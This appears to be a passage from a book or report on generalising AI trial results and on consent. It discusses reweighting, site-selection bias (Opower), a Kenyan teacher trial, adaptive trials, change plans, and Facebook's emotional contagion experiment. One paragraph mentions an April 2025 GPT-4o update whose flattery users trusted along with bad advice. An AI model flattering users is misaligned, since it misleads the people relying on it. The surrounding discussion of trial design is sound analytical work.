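Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when such a step is justified. They complain that researchers prefer to list what might go wrong, because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions", and seldom state what would have to be true for a result to carry over. For two populations that differ only in their mix of cases, *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives this transport formula, with P for probabilities in the trial and P′ for those in the new population:

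P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z)

Here x is the use of the system, y is an error and z is the type of case. The "do" means that someone introduces the system, as in a trial, instead of observing people who chose it. The formula multiplies the trial's error rate for each type of case by that type's share of the new population, then adds up the results (Σ). With two types of case, it is the sum above.

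The formula assumes that each type of case has the same error rate in both populations. If complex cases in the new population come with worse records, and the system gets 8% of them wrong, the true overall rate will be 4.5% and the forecast of 3.0% will be too low. Organisers must also know the new mix of cases. Even then, the error rate for one type may be estimated from very few cases. A trial of 1,000 cases, 90% of them simple, would include about 100 complex ones and perhaps five errors among them. That result is compatible with a true error rate for complex cases of about 2% to 11%.

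Every type of case in the new population must also have had some chance of entering the trial, a condition statisticians call positivity. Without it, the formula requires an error rate that nobody has measured. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that does not treat a certain kind of throat tumour, so a model built on its records cannot make predictions for patients who have one. A model built on data from adults can make a prediction for a 16-year-old only by assuming that the pattern among adults continues below 18. In *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025), which applies the results of an addiction treatment trial to a wider population, the gap is among Hispanic women with a history of using both amphetamines and benzodiazepines, a type of sedative.

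Even a small group missing from a trial can make the overall error rate very uncertain. If 10% of the new population belongs to a group absent from the trial, and everyone else has an error rate of 3.0%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%. Organisers can narrow that range only by collecting data on the group or by making assumptions about it. Alternatively, they can limit their claims to a population closer to the one in the trial. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) offers a method for changing the target population in a few respects so that it overlaps better with the trial. If a developer releases a language model only to vetted partners, such as security engineers, the trial leaves out almost everyone in the wider population, and reweighting the partners' sessions cannot make up for the missing data.

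### The first sites to volunteer

Reweighting has been tested unusually well on letters that Opower, an American company, mails to households. Each letter compares the household's energy use with that of 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tried the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used detailed data from the first ten sites to forecast the savings at the next 101. The letters were much the same everywhere, so differences in the results probably came from the people and places.

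At the first ten sites, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. Reweighting those households to resemble the ones at later sites gave a forecast of about 1.7% for the later sites, and a second method of adjustment gave about 1.9%. The actual average reduction at the later sites was 1.26%. The forecasts were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, or roughly a third to a half of the actual reduction. For a national programme, that error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

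The second method moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Homes with electric heating had saved more, and the later sites had more of these homes, so the method predicted larger savings there. The later sites saved less, largely for reasons that the household data did not capture.

Allcott found several reasons why the early sites did better. Utilities often began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Areas with richer and more environmentally minded customers adopted the letters sooner and also responded to them more. Many for-profit utilities waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because those customers trusted the company less. Little of this was deliberate, apart from starting with heavy users. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities and went ahead with the first ten that agreed. The differences between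 utilities that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline.

This is one programme, and a letter is much simpler than an AI system. But the same thing could easily happen in a hospital trial, since the first hospitals to volunteer are likely to have keen doctors and good computer systems. Allcott also shows that US hospitals that host clinical trials are larger than others and offer more advanced technology. A trial can also understate a new tool's benefit, because a hospital that tries every new idea may already have good safeguards, leaving less for the tool to improve.

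Randomised trials are still worth running despite these limits. Allcott found that a forecast based on trials at other sites was more accurate than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself.

### A different operator

A trial in Kenya changed who ran a teaching programme but kept the rest of it the same. Earlier trials, many run by charities, had found that extra teachers on short contracts improved children's learning. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether Kenya's government could get the same result. They randomly divided 192 state schools into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher, one got a teacher through the charity World Vision, and one got a teacher on the same terms through the Ministry of Education.

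After 17 months, test scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools without an extra teacher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The gain in the government's schools was effectively zero, at 0.02 standard deviations.

These figures depend on an adjustment for earlier test scores. Without it, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The government's schools happened to start with higher scores, so the adjustment reduced their apparent gain. Bold and colleagues looked for errors in the random assignment and the data, found nothing serious, and preferred the adjusted figures. This is reasonable, but the evidence that the effect vanished is weaker than the headline result suggests. The gap was significant at the usual 5% level in only one of the two adjusted analyses.

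A real gap would have plausible causes. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that teachers in the government's schools were in class 63% of the time, compared with 73% in the charity's. Their pay was delayed by three months instead of two, and fewer of their schools had a monitoring visit. Of the weaknesses in monitoring and pay, Bold and colleagues could link only the late pay to smaller gains in test scores.

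Politics probably mattered too. The ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide in October 2010, a year before the trial's final tests. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them and had won by September 2011. The government's teachers in the trial were less likely to believe that their jobs depended on their work. A small pilot run by a charity would probably not have revealed this problem, because it is unlikely to provoke a national union.

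The government might have done better with a different design. Its best result, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations, came from schools that combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the local committees that oversaw the teachers. Only four schools had this combination, so the figure is very uncertain, and the ministry did not adopt the design nationally. Even so, it would make sense for the eventual operator of an AI system to run at least one stage of the trial. Penda's own coaches persuaded its clinicians to act on AI Consult's warnings, and a health ministry that bought the software would have to find its own coaches.

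### Trials that continue while the model changes

Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that developers can freeze a medical AI system for a trial. Even if the model stays fixed, doctors find new ways of using it, which also affects the results. Hospitals may soon also run many models that affect one another, which would make it hard to test one alone. Rosenthal and colleagues would therefore test the whole arrangement, including the model, its users, the screens they see and the procedure for updates. The hospital would track outcomes such as readmissions within 30 days. If these got worse, it could retrain or replace the model, or teach staff to use it better.

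They cite the precedent of early cancer trials, whose organisers have for more than 30 years used earlier patients' results to choose the dose for the next patients.

The main objection is that the system changes during the trial, so the combined results don't describe any single version. The same objection applies to any adaptive trial in which the treatment itself changes. Imagine four successive versions that each treat 2,500 patients, with error rates of 2%, 2%, 1% and 5%. The average is 2.5%, so the trial would meet a 3% limit even though the current version exceeds it. Continuous monitoring should soon detect a jump that large, but it would take much longer to detect a rare and serious fault. If each version treats only 300 patients before it is replaced, then even if the current version has no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for its failure rate, however many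 patients the earlier versions treated.

Rosenthal and colleagues argue that the whole system's performance is what matters, even if nobody can separate the model's contribution from everything else. That measure works well for the hospital running the trial, which is deciding whether to continue. It is less useful to a second hospital, where the staff would be different and the copy of the model would learn different things.

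Retraining a model on data from live use can also make it worse. Fosset and colleagues describe a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its warnings lead doctors to treat patients early, so more of them recover. If the developer then retrains the model on those patients' records, the model may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

One solution, which Fosset and colleagues suggest, is a platform trial that compares versions directly. The organisers add each new version as an extra group and drop old ones. If they assign patients at random among the current versions, they can tell an improvement in the model from an improvement in the hospital. However, each version is used on fewer patients, so the trial takes longer to produce a result for any of them.

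Rosenthal and colleagues expect their approach to help less with predictable tasks, such as reading medical images. They also warn that continual learning may be too risky for surgical robots or systems that work without human supervision.

### Change plans and new trials

Medical device regulators use predetermined change control plans as a compromise between freezing a product and letting it change freely. The manufacturer states in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what effect it expects. Once the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan needs a fresh review.

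The FDA already accepts such plans. In August 2026, an international forum of device regulators finalised its principles for other countries that want to adopt these plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The rules for devices that use generative AI are less settled. The same month, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards.

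Fosset and colleagues invent an example of how a plan might work. Three months after a hospital installs a sepsis model, the model's predictions become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off the warnings for that group and finds that a change in its routines has altered when data reach the model. Engineers recalibrate the model, which the plan allows, and run the new version in shadow mode for seven days before switching the warnings back on. That week can show that the predictions are accurate again, but not whether doctors will trust warnings that were recently wrong.

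Change plans work best when the manufacturer controls the changes, but many products now use another company's language model. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that such a product can start to behave differently without any visible change in its own code, because the supplier released a new model or somebody edited the documents it uses. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version of the model and repeating its tests before accepting a new one.

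A plan also needs a rule for when more testing is not enough and the product needs another trial. Fosset and colleagues propose three levels of response:

| What monitoring shows | Response |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drifts within limits set beforehand, with no measurable effect on patients | Keep monitoring |
| Performance falls in a way that may affect patients, for example in a vulnerable group | Run a new trial that measures both the model's performance and patients' health |
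| A major failure, or a major change in the setting, such as a new definition of the disease | Pause the system and run a full trial before using it again |

They designed this scheme for models that predict risks, and consider it necessary but insufficient for language models. It also mostly responds to warning signs, which may appear only after patients have been harmed. Some changes should lead to a new trial even if nothing has gone wrong. These include a new group of patients, a new task, or less human review, as when a tool that drafted letters begins to send them.

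### Designs that make results carry over

Reweighting and retesting can partly make up for a narrow trial. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) calls a more representative trial the better solution, though often a difficult one. Four design choices help make a trial more representative.

Organisers who pick varied sites, such as a rural clinic with a slow connection as well as a city hospital, are more likely to find local failures early, and they leave fewer groups out. But every site adds contracts, training and data checks, and a fixed budget covers fewer cases at each one. Varied sites also don't guarantee an accurate forecast. Opower's first ten sites were spread across the United States, and the forecast based on them was still much too high.

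Choosing sites at random addresses that problem more directly. Results at Opower's sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average for ten randomly chosen sites would typically differ from the average for all 111 by about 0.14 points (0.45 ÷ √10). The average for the first ten sites was off by more than twice as much. Allcott found that sites that volunteered remained a worse guide than randomly chosen sites until nearly all 111 had joined.

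Sites can refuse to take part in a trial. When evaluators of an American job-training programme approached 200 centres in the 1980s, only 16 eventually agreed. A government can require its own hospitals to join, but reluctant staff may use the system badly. A company usually has to pay sites or spend months persuading them. Recruiting at least a few reluctant sites is worth the effort, because they may resemble later customers more closely than enthusiastic sites do.

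If every site will get the system eventually, organisers can run a stepped-wedge trial, described in the section on drug trials, and draw lots for the order. With 12 hospitals and two starting each month, the first two should be no keener to use the system than the last two. Organisers can also check the earlier results against each new pair. They could publish a forecast before each step and pause the rollout if the next hospitals do much worse than predicted.

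A random order also has drawbacks. Eager hospitals have to wait, unready ones may have to start, and all 12 must collect data from the beginning. A harmful system will also reach every site unless somebody has the power to stop the rollout. The developer should avoid updates during those six months, or test them separately, because a new version in month four would make it hard to tell whether different results at later hospitals came from the hospitals or from the update.

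The easiest option is to publish which people and sites the trial left out, and how many refused. Bold and colleagues did this well. They explain that they left out schools with relatively few pupils per teacher, and that the government and the charity chose the districts partly according to where the charity had its offices. Readers can therefore judge which schools the result might apply to. A company that publishes its exclusions may lose sales, because some customers will see that nobody has tested the product on people like theirs.

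Such a list helps only if people act on it. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on a hardened artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons whose patients had low death rates. The operation did well in the trials, and its use then nearly doubled. Allcott cites a later study that found patients died significantly more often at hospitals outside the trials. A hospital unlike those in an AI trial can at least run the system in shadow mode on its own patients before relying on it.

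## Who consents to a trial in public

A trial is a better guide to wider use if it includes reluctant people as well as keen ones, but medical research normally lets people refuse. Few organisers of public AI trials have asked everyone they exposed for consent. Some could easily have asked, but others had no practical way to do so and needed another justification for putting people at risk.

### What research consent requires

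*Social Data*, a review of research that uses online data, lists five parts of informed consent: researchers disclose all relevant information, and people are capable of weighing it, decide freely, give explicit permission, and can withdraw at any point. Under the US rules in Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)*, people also need enough time to decide and an explanation they can understand, and researchers must minimise any pressure on them.

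In the United States, the main rules on research with people are called the Common Rule. An institutional review board, a committee that usually belongs to a university or hospital, must approve a study before it begins and can suspend it later. A federal office oversees these boards. The FDA enforces similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, and many other countries have research ethics committees.

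### Tests outside the rules

The Common Rule covers research that federal departments conduct or support, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). A company that pays for its own test is therefore usually exempt, unless the product is a drug or medical device. The rule also defines research as work designed to produce general knowledge, so a company that compares two versions of a chatbot only to choose the better one can argue that it isn't doing research. Similarly, *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* explains that a hospital's test of a minor change to usual care may count as quality improvement rather than research, even if the hospital assigns patients at random.

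Companies have to obey privacy and consumer law, but users get few of the protections that research subjects have. Social media platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*.

University researchers can use the same platforms. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* describes an experiment that used Meta's advertising tools to compare messages about Covid-19 vaccination in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's review board approved the experiment without informed consent because Meta gave the researchers only aggregate statistics. Reporting only aggregates protects people's privacy, but it doesn't let them choose whether to be in an experiment.

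Governments have their own exception. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) let a review board waive consent for a study of public benefit programmes if state or local officials ran or approved the study and it could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) still provides for such waivers. Neither condition limits the study's risk. An American city could seek a waiver to test a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, although a needless fraud investigation can be serious for the person investigated.

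### Users, applicants and bystanders

Whether individual consent is possible depends largely on how a person encounters the system.

| Person | Is individual consent possible? | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| User, such as a patient who renews a prescription through an AI system | Yes, before the first use | Little, if the ordinary service is still available |
| Person subject to a decision, such as a welfare applicant | Yes, if there is another way to get a decision | Possibly the benefit, or the authority's trust |
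| Bystander, such as a pedestrian near a robotaxi | Not in practice | Staying off the street |

Users are the easiest people to ask for consent, but a click is weak evidence that they understood, especially if the disclosures leave out as much as Utah's do. Refusing also becomes harder as people come to depend on a product. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years can't easily leave to avoid one experiment.

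A welfare applicant who must accept the new system or lose the benefit has no free choice. The authority can fix this by keeping the old process open, which costs money but also provides a comparison group. This option works less well when the system is used to detect wrongdoing, because refusing may itself arouse suspicion, as it did when Londoners avoided the police cameras.

A robotaxi company cannot get consent in advance from every pedestrian its cars might encounter. Bystanders also often have the least to gain from a trial. Passengers get a ride, but pedestrians share the risk, and their only possible benefit is safer roads in the future.

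### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds, the stream of posts from their friends. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether emotions could spread without direct contact between people.

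Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. It hid positive posts from some users' feeds and negative posts from others'. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, the software hid a similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

The experiment then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. These are the changes compared with the control groups:

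| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words per 10,000 | Negative words per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10 fewer | 4 more |
| Negative | 6 more | 7 fewer |

The largest of these effects was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that the effects still mattered because even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. But the experiment measured words, which are an imperfect guide to how people felt.

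Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy. This did not meet the five-part standard, because users did not know about the experiment and so could not weigh its risks, refuse to join or withdraw.

Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock had worked on the study, decided that its research protection programme did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. But Verma was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

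*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* goes further and says the experiment manipulated and harmed its participants. The averages suggest very little harm, but they could hide a larger effect on a few people. An average loss of one positive word per 1,000 could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that one person in 20 wrote 20 fewer per 1,000 and nobody else changed. Facebook selected participants from everyone who used the site in English, so the experiment probably included some people who were depressed.

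The best argument for the experiment is that Facebook already used software to select which posts to show, and kept changing how that software worked. If Facebook had hidden more negative posts from everyone without measuring the result, few people would have called it an experiment.

### Objections to comparing two acceptable policies

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who had defended the Facebook experiment, later tested whether people judge experiments more harshly than untested changes. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the director printed the checklist on every doctor's badge, put it on posters, or randomly assigned patients to one of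 those two methods. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badge 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

The pattern appeared in most of the other settings too, and among healthcare workers. In the four studies whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or told the people involved, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. The director had not asked anyone in either case.

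*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody minds experiments. Meyer's figures on driverless cars fit this explanation. About 12% and 19% of participants objected to the two policies, and 28% objected to comparing them. If nobody objected to both policies, about 31% would have had a reason to object to the comparison.

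Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios and found that people rated the experiment about as highly as the policy they liked less. They thought the hospital scenario had a different flaw, because only the experiment showed a director who knew of two ways to save lives and used just one for each patient.

To answer the first criticism, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. The exception was driverless cars, where 42% ranked the experiment best.

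Later studies have not settled the dispute. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reported seven replications with 5,200 people and found too little evidence of a common pattern. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that the one direct replication had reproduced the effect. The other six changed the scenarios in several ways at once, so it was unclear why the effect had disappeared. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues) found the least aversion to trials of new Covid-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could plausibly claim to know already whether they worked.

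People also seem more willing to run experiments than their moral judgements suggest. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how a programme should encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. In one group, 39% considered an experiment the most moral option. In a second group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. Participants could earn money by predicting the results, and the stakes for the households were low, so support might be weaker for an experiment with medical care.

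People therefore seem averse to experiments in some settings, but far from all. This aversion may still discourage officials from running them. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to launch an uncertain programme on a large scale than to introduce it gradually and study it.

Some objections to experiments are also reasonable. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes resentment among poor households that missed out on money because of a random draw. People who accept an untested policy but not an experiment, when neither has their consent, could resolve the inconsistency by objecting to both.

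### Substitutes for individual consent

Organisers who cannot ask everyone have several alternatives, each with different weaknesses.

**A waiver.** Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent if the study meets five conditions. LSU's copy of an older version has four of them, and a later revision added the one on identifiable data:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare.
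- The research could not practicably be done without it.
- If the research uses identifiable data or samples, it could not practicably use anonymous ones.
- Where appropriate, researchers tell people about the study afterwards.

An FDA rule (2023) allows similar waivers in the trials the agency regulates. Facebook's experiment might have met some of these conditions. The average risk was low, and users who knew that Facebook was hiding cheerful posts might have written differently. But Facebook could have invited people to join a study of the News Feed without revealing its exact purpose. It could also have told all 689,003 users afterwards, offered to delete their data and pointed anyone distressed to help. A review board might have required both steps, and neither would have ruined the experiment.

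**Rules for trials that randomise groups.** The 2012 *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* makes 15 recommendations. It asks researchers to justify using a cluster design, identify the participants, and obtain their consent unless an ethics committee waives it. Researchers may have to assign a group before they can ask its members for consent. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* argues that this is acceptable if they ask at the earliest opportunity, before any intervention or data collection.

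Penda's trials in Nairobi assigned the tool to some clinicians and not others, and each clinician saw many patients. The assignment was made before a patient arrived, but staff could still ask for the patient's consent before the consultation. In the second trial, staff asked every patient, which suggests that the first didn't have to rely on a general consent form alone. Clinicians need protection as well, since employees may find it hard to refuse a trial that their employer is running. *The ethics of cluster randomized trials requires further evaluation* counts health workers as research subjects, along with patients whom a trial affects only indirectly.

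A mayor or hospital director can let researchers into a town or hospital, but generally can't consent for the people in it. Experienced researchers struggle to find someone with legitimate authority over a whole community, according to *Researchers’ perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials*.

Amsterdam had two bodies that could have consented on residents' behalf. The elected city council had political authority, but it represented all residents, not only the people Smart Check would score. The Participation Council represented those people, but it could only advise, and the city continued after it objected. A body's agreement can replace individual consent only if the body has the power to refuse. The organisers should also choose the body before they know its answer.

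OpenAI could have announced its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and let users opt out by keeping the old version for a few weeks. This would have taken little effort, since the company still had the old version and soon restored it for everyone. But an opt-out protects people only from harms they can recognise, so it would have helped users who disliked the new style but not those who enjoyed the flattery and trusted the bad advice.

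**Compensation.** A company can promise to pay anyone its trial injures, without making them prove fault. This suits a robotaxi collision like Cruise's, because the victim is identifiable and the cars record what happened. But Cruise's written report omitted that its car had dragged the victim, so victims would need access to the recordings. A payment also can't undo an injury, and a rich company might treat it as the price of putting other people at risk. Compensation works even less well for harm that nobody traces to the trial.

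### New technology as a social experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel tries to combine such protections. He calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of using it that they can't reliably judge its risks and benefits. Introducing it is then an experiment, whether or not anyone plans to learn from it. He adapts four principles from medical ethics into 16 conditions for an acceptable one:

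- Avoiding harm: there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. Organisers monitor the technology while protecting privacy, can and will change or stop the experiment, contain the risks, and expand deliberately. They also avoid becoming locked in to the technology or making society less resilient.
- Doing good: people can reasonably expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for running and stopping the experiment.
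- Respecting autonomy: those affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body approves it.
- Justice: vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or particularly benefit. Risks and benefits are fairly shared, and organisers reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it.

A company could get signed consent from every user and still fail to meet the framework's conditions, because it had no way to stop the trial or because the risks fell on other people. Under the first condition, the Met also could not have tested basic accuracy on the public before trying it on volunteers.

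One objection is that almost every product is new in some respect, so calling them all experiments makes the word meaningless. Van de Poel can reply that experience with a technology comes in degrees, so a chatbot that prescribes drugs might need democratic approval even though a new font in a chatbot doesn't. But the framework includes no threshold, so somebody has to choose one. Calling a careless launch an experiment could also make it sound scientific.

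The conditions can also conflict. Van de Poel does not want to give every individual a veto, but a pedestrian can fully withdraw from a robotaxi trial only if the cars leave the area, so a full right to withdraw would amount to a veto. A right only to walk elsewhere offers little protection. Democratic approval doesn't solve this, because a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. It is also unclear whose approval would count for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries.

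The 16 conditions have no fixed weights, so applying them takes much judgement. They are more useful as questions for an independent committee than as a form that a company fills in about its own product.

### When the willing differ from the rest

Consent protects people, but it can make a trial less accurate. Let r be the share of people who agree to take part, A the system's error rate among them, and R its error rate among those who refuse. The trial measures A, which differs from the rate for everyone by

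(1 − r) × (A − R)

Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients agree to let an AI system assess them, and it makes errors in 2% of their cases. It would make errors in 7% of the others, perhaps because many of them speak another language, which also kept them from understanding the consent form. The error rate across all patients would be 3%, but the trial would measure 2%. If only 40% agreed and each group's error rate stayed the same, the overall rate would be 5%, and the trial would still measure 2%.

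Meyer and colleagues suggest that people who dislike experiments may be less likely to volunteer and more likely to drop out. The problem affects even trials meant to reflect ordinary care. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of such trials published from 2014 to 2019, found that 85% obtained consent.

Refusals cause the most trouble when the people who refuse are the ones the system is meant to find. About 30 in every 1,000 welfare applications in Amsterdam were fraudulent. If 90% of honest applicants and 20% of dishonest ones agreed to a trial, each 1,000 applicants would yield 873 honest participants and six dishonest ones, too few to show whether the system could detect fraud. A silent run on everyone's applications would avoid this problem. It would still intrude on their privacy, but nobody would face an investigation because of it, so public notice and independent approval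 could reasonably replace consent.

A different bias arises if people know which group they are in when they decide whether to take part. Suppose 30% of patients refuse on wards with an AI system and 5% refuse on wards without it. If the sickest patients are the most likely to refuse, the AI wards will seem to have better results even if the system does nothing. Staff can reduce this bias by giving all patients the same information and asking for consent before patients know whether their ward uses the system.

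Another solution is to assign people at random first and ask only those who would get the new system. The organisers compare everyone by original assignment, including those who refused, which keeps the comparison fair but weakens the measured effect. If 20% refuse, and the offer itself changes nothing, the trial will show only 80% of the effect on those who accept. The trial would then need about 56% more people to detect the effect (1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.56). *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that the public generally accepted this design, although the example used was a common food supplement. People in the comparison group must also let researchers use their records, and the trial can't show how the system would have affected those who refused.

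To learn about reluctant people, organisers could offer a random half of those they invite help with joining, such as an interpreter or a home visit. If the error rate is higher in that half, where more people join, it is probably higher still among those who refuse even with help. Larger payments might also recruit more people, but could pressure those who need the money.

A staged trial can also change its form of consent as the evidence grows. The first users of a risky system could be volunteers who have given full consent, since the least is known about the dangers at that point. Once the serious risks appear low, an independent committee could allow a later stage to include everyone except those who opt out. That stage should start small, because the volunteers' good results may not apply to people included by default.
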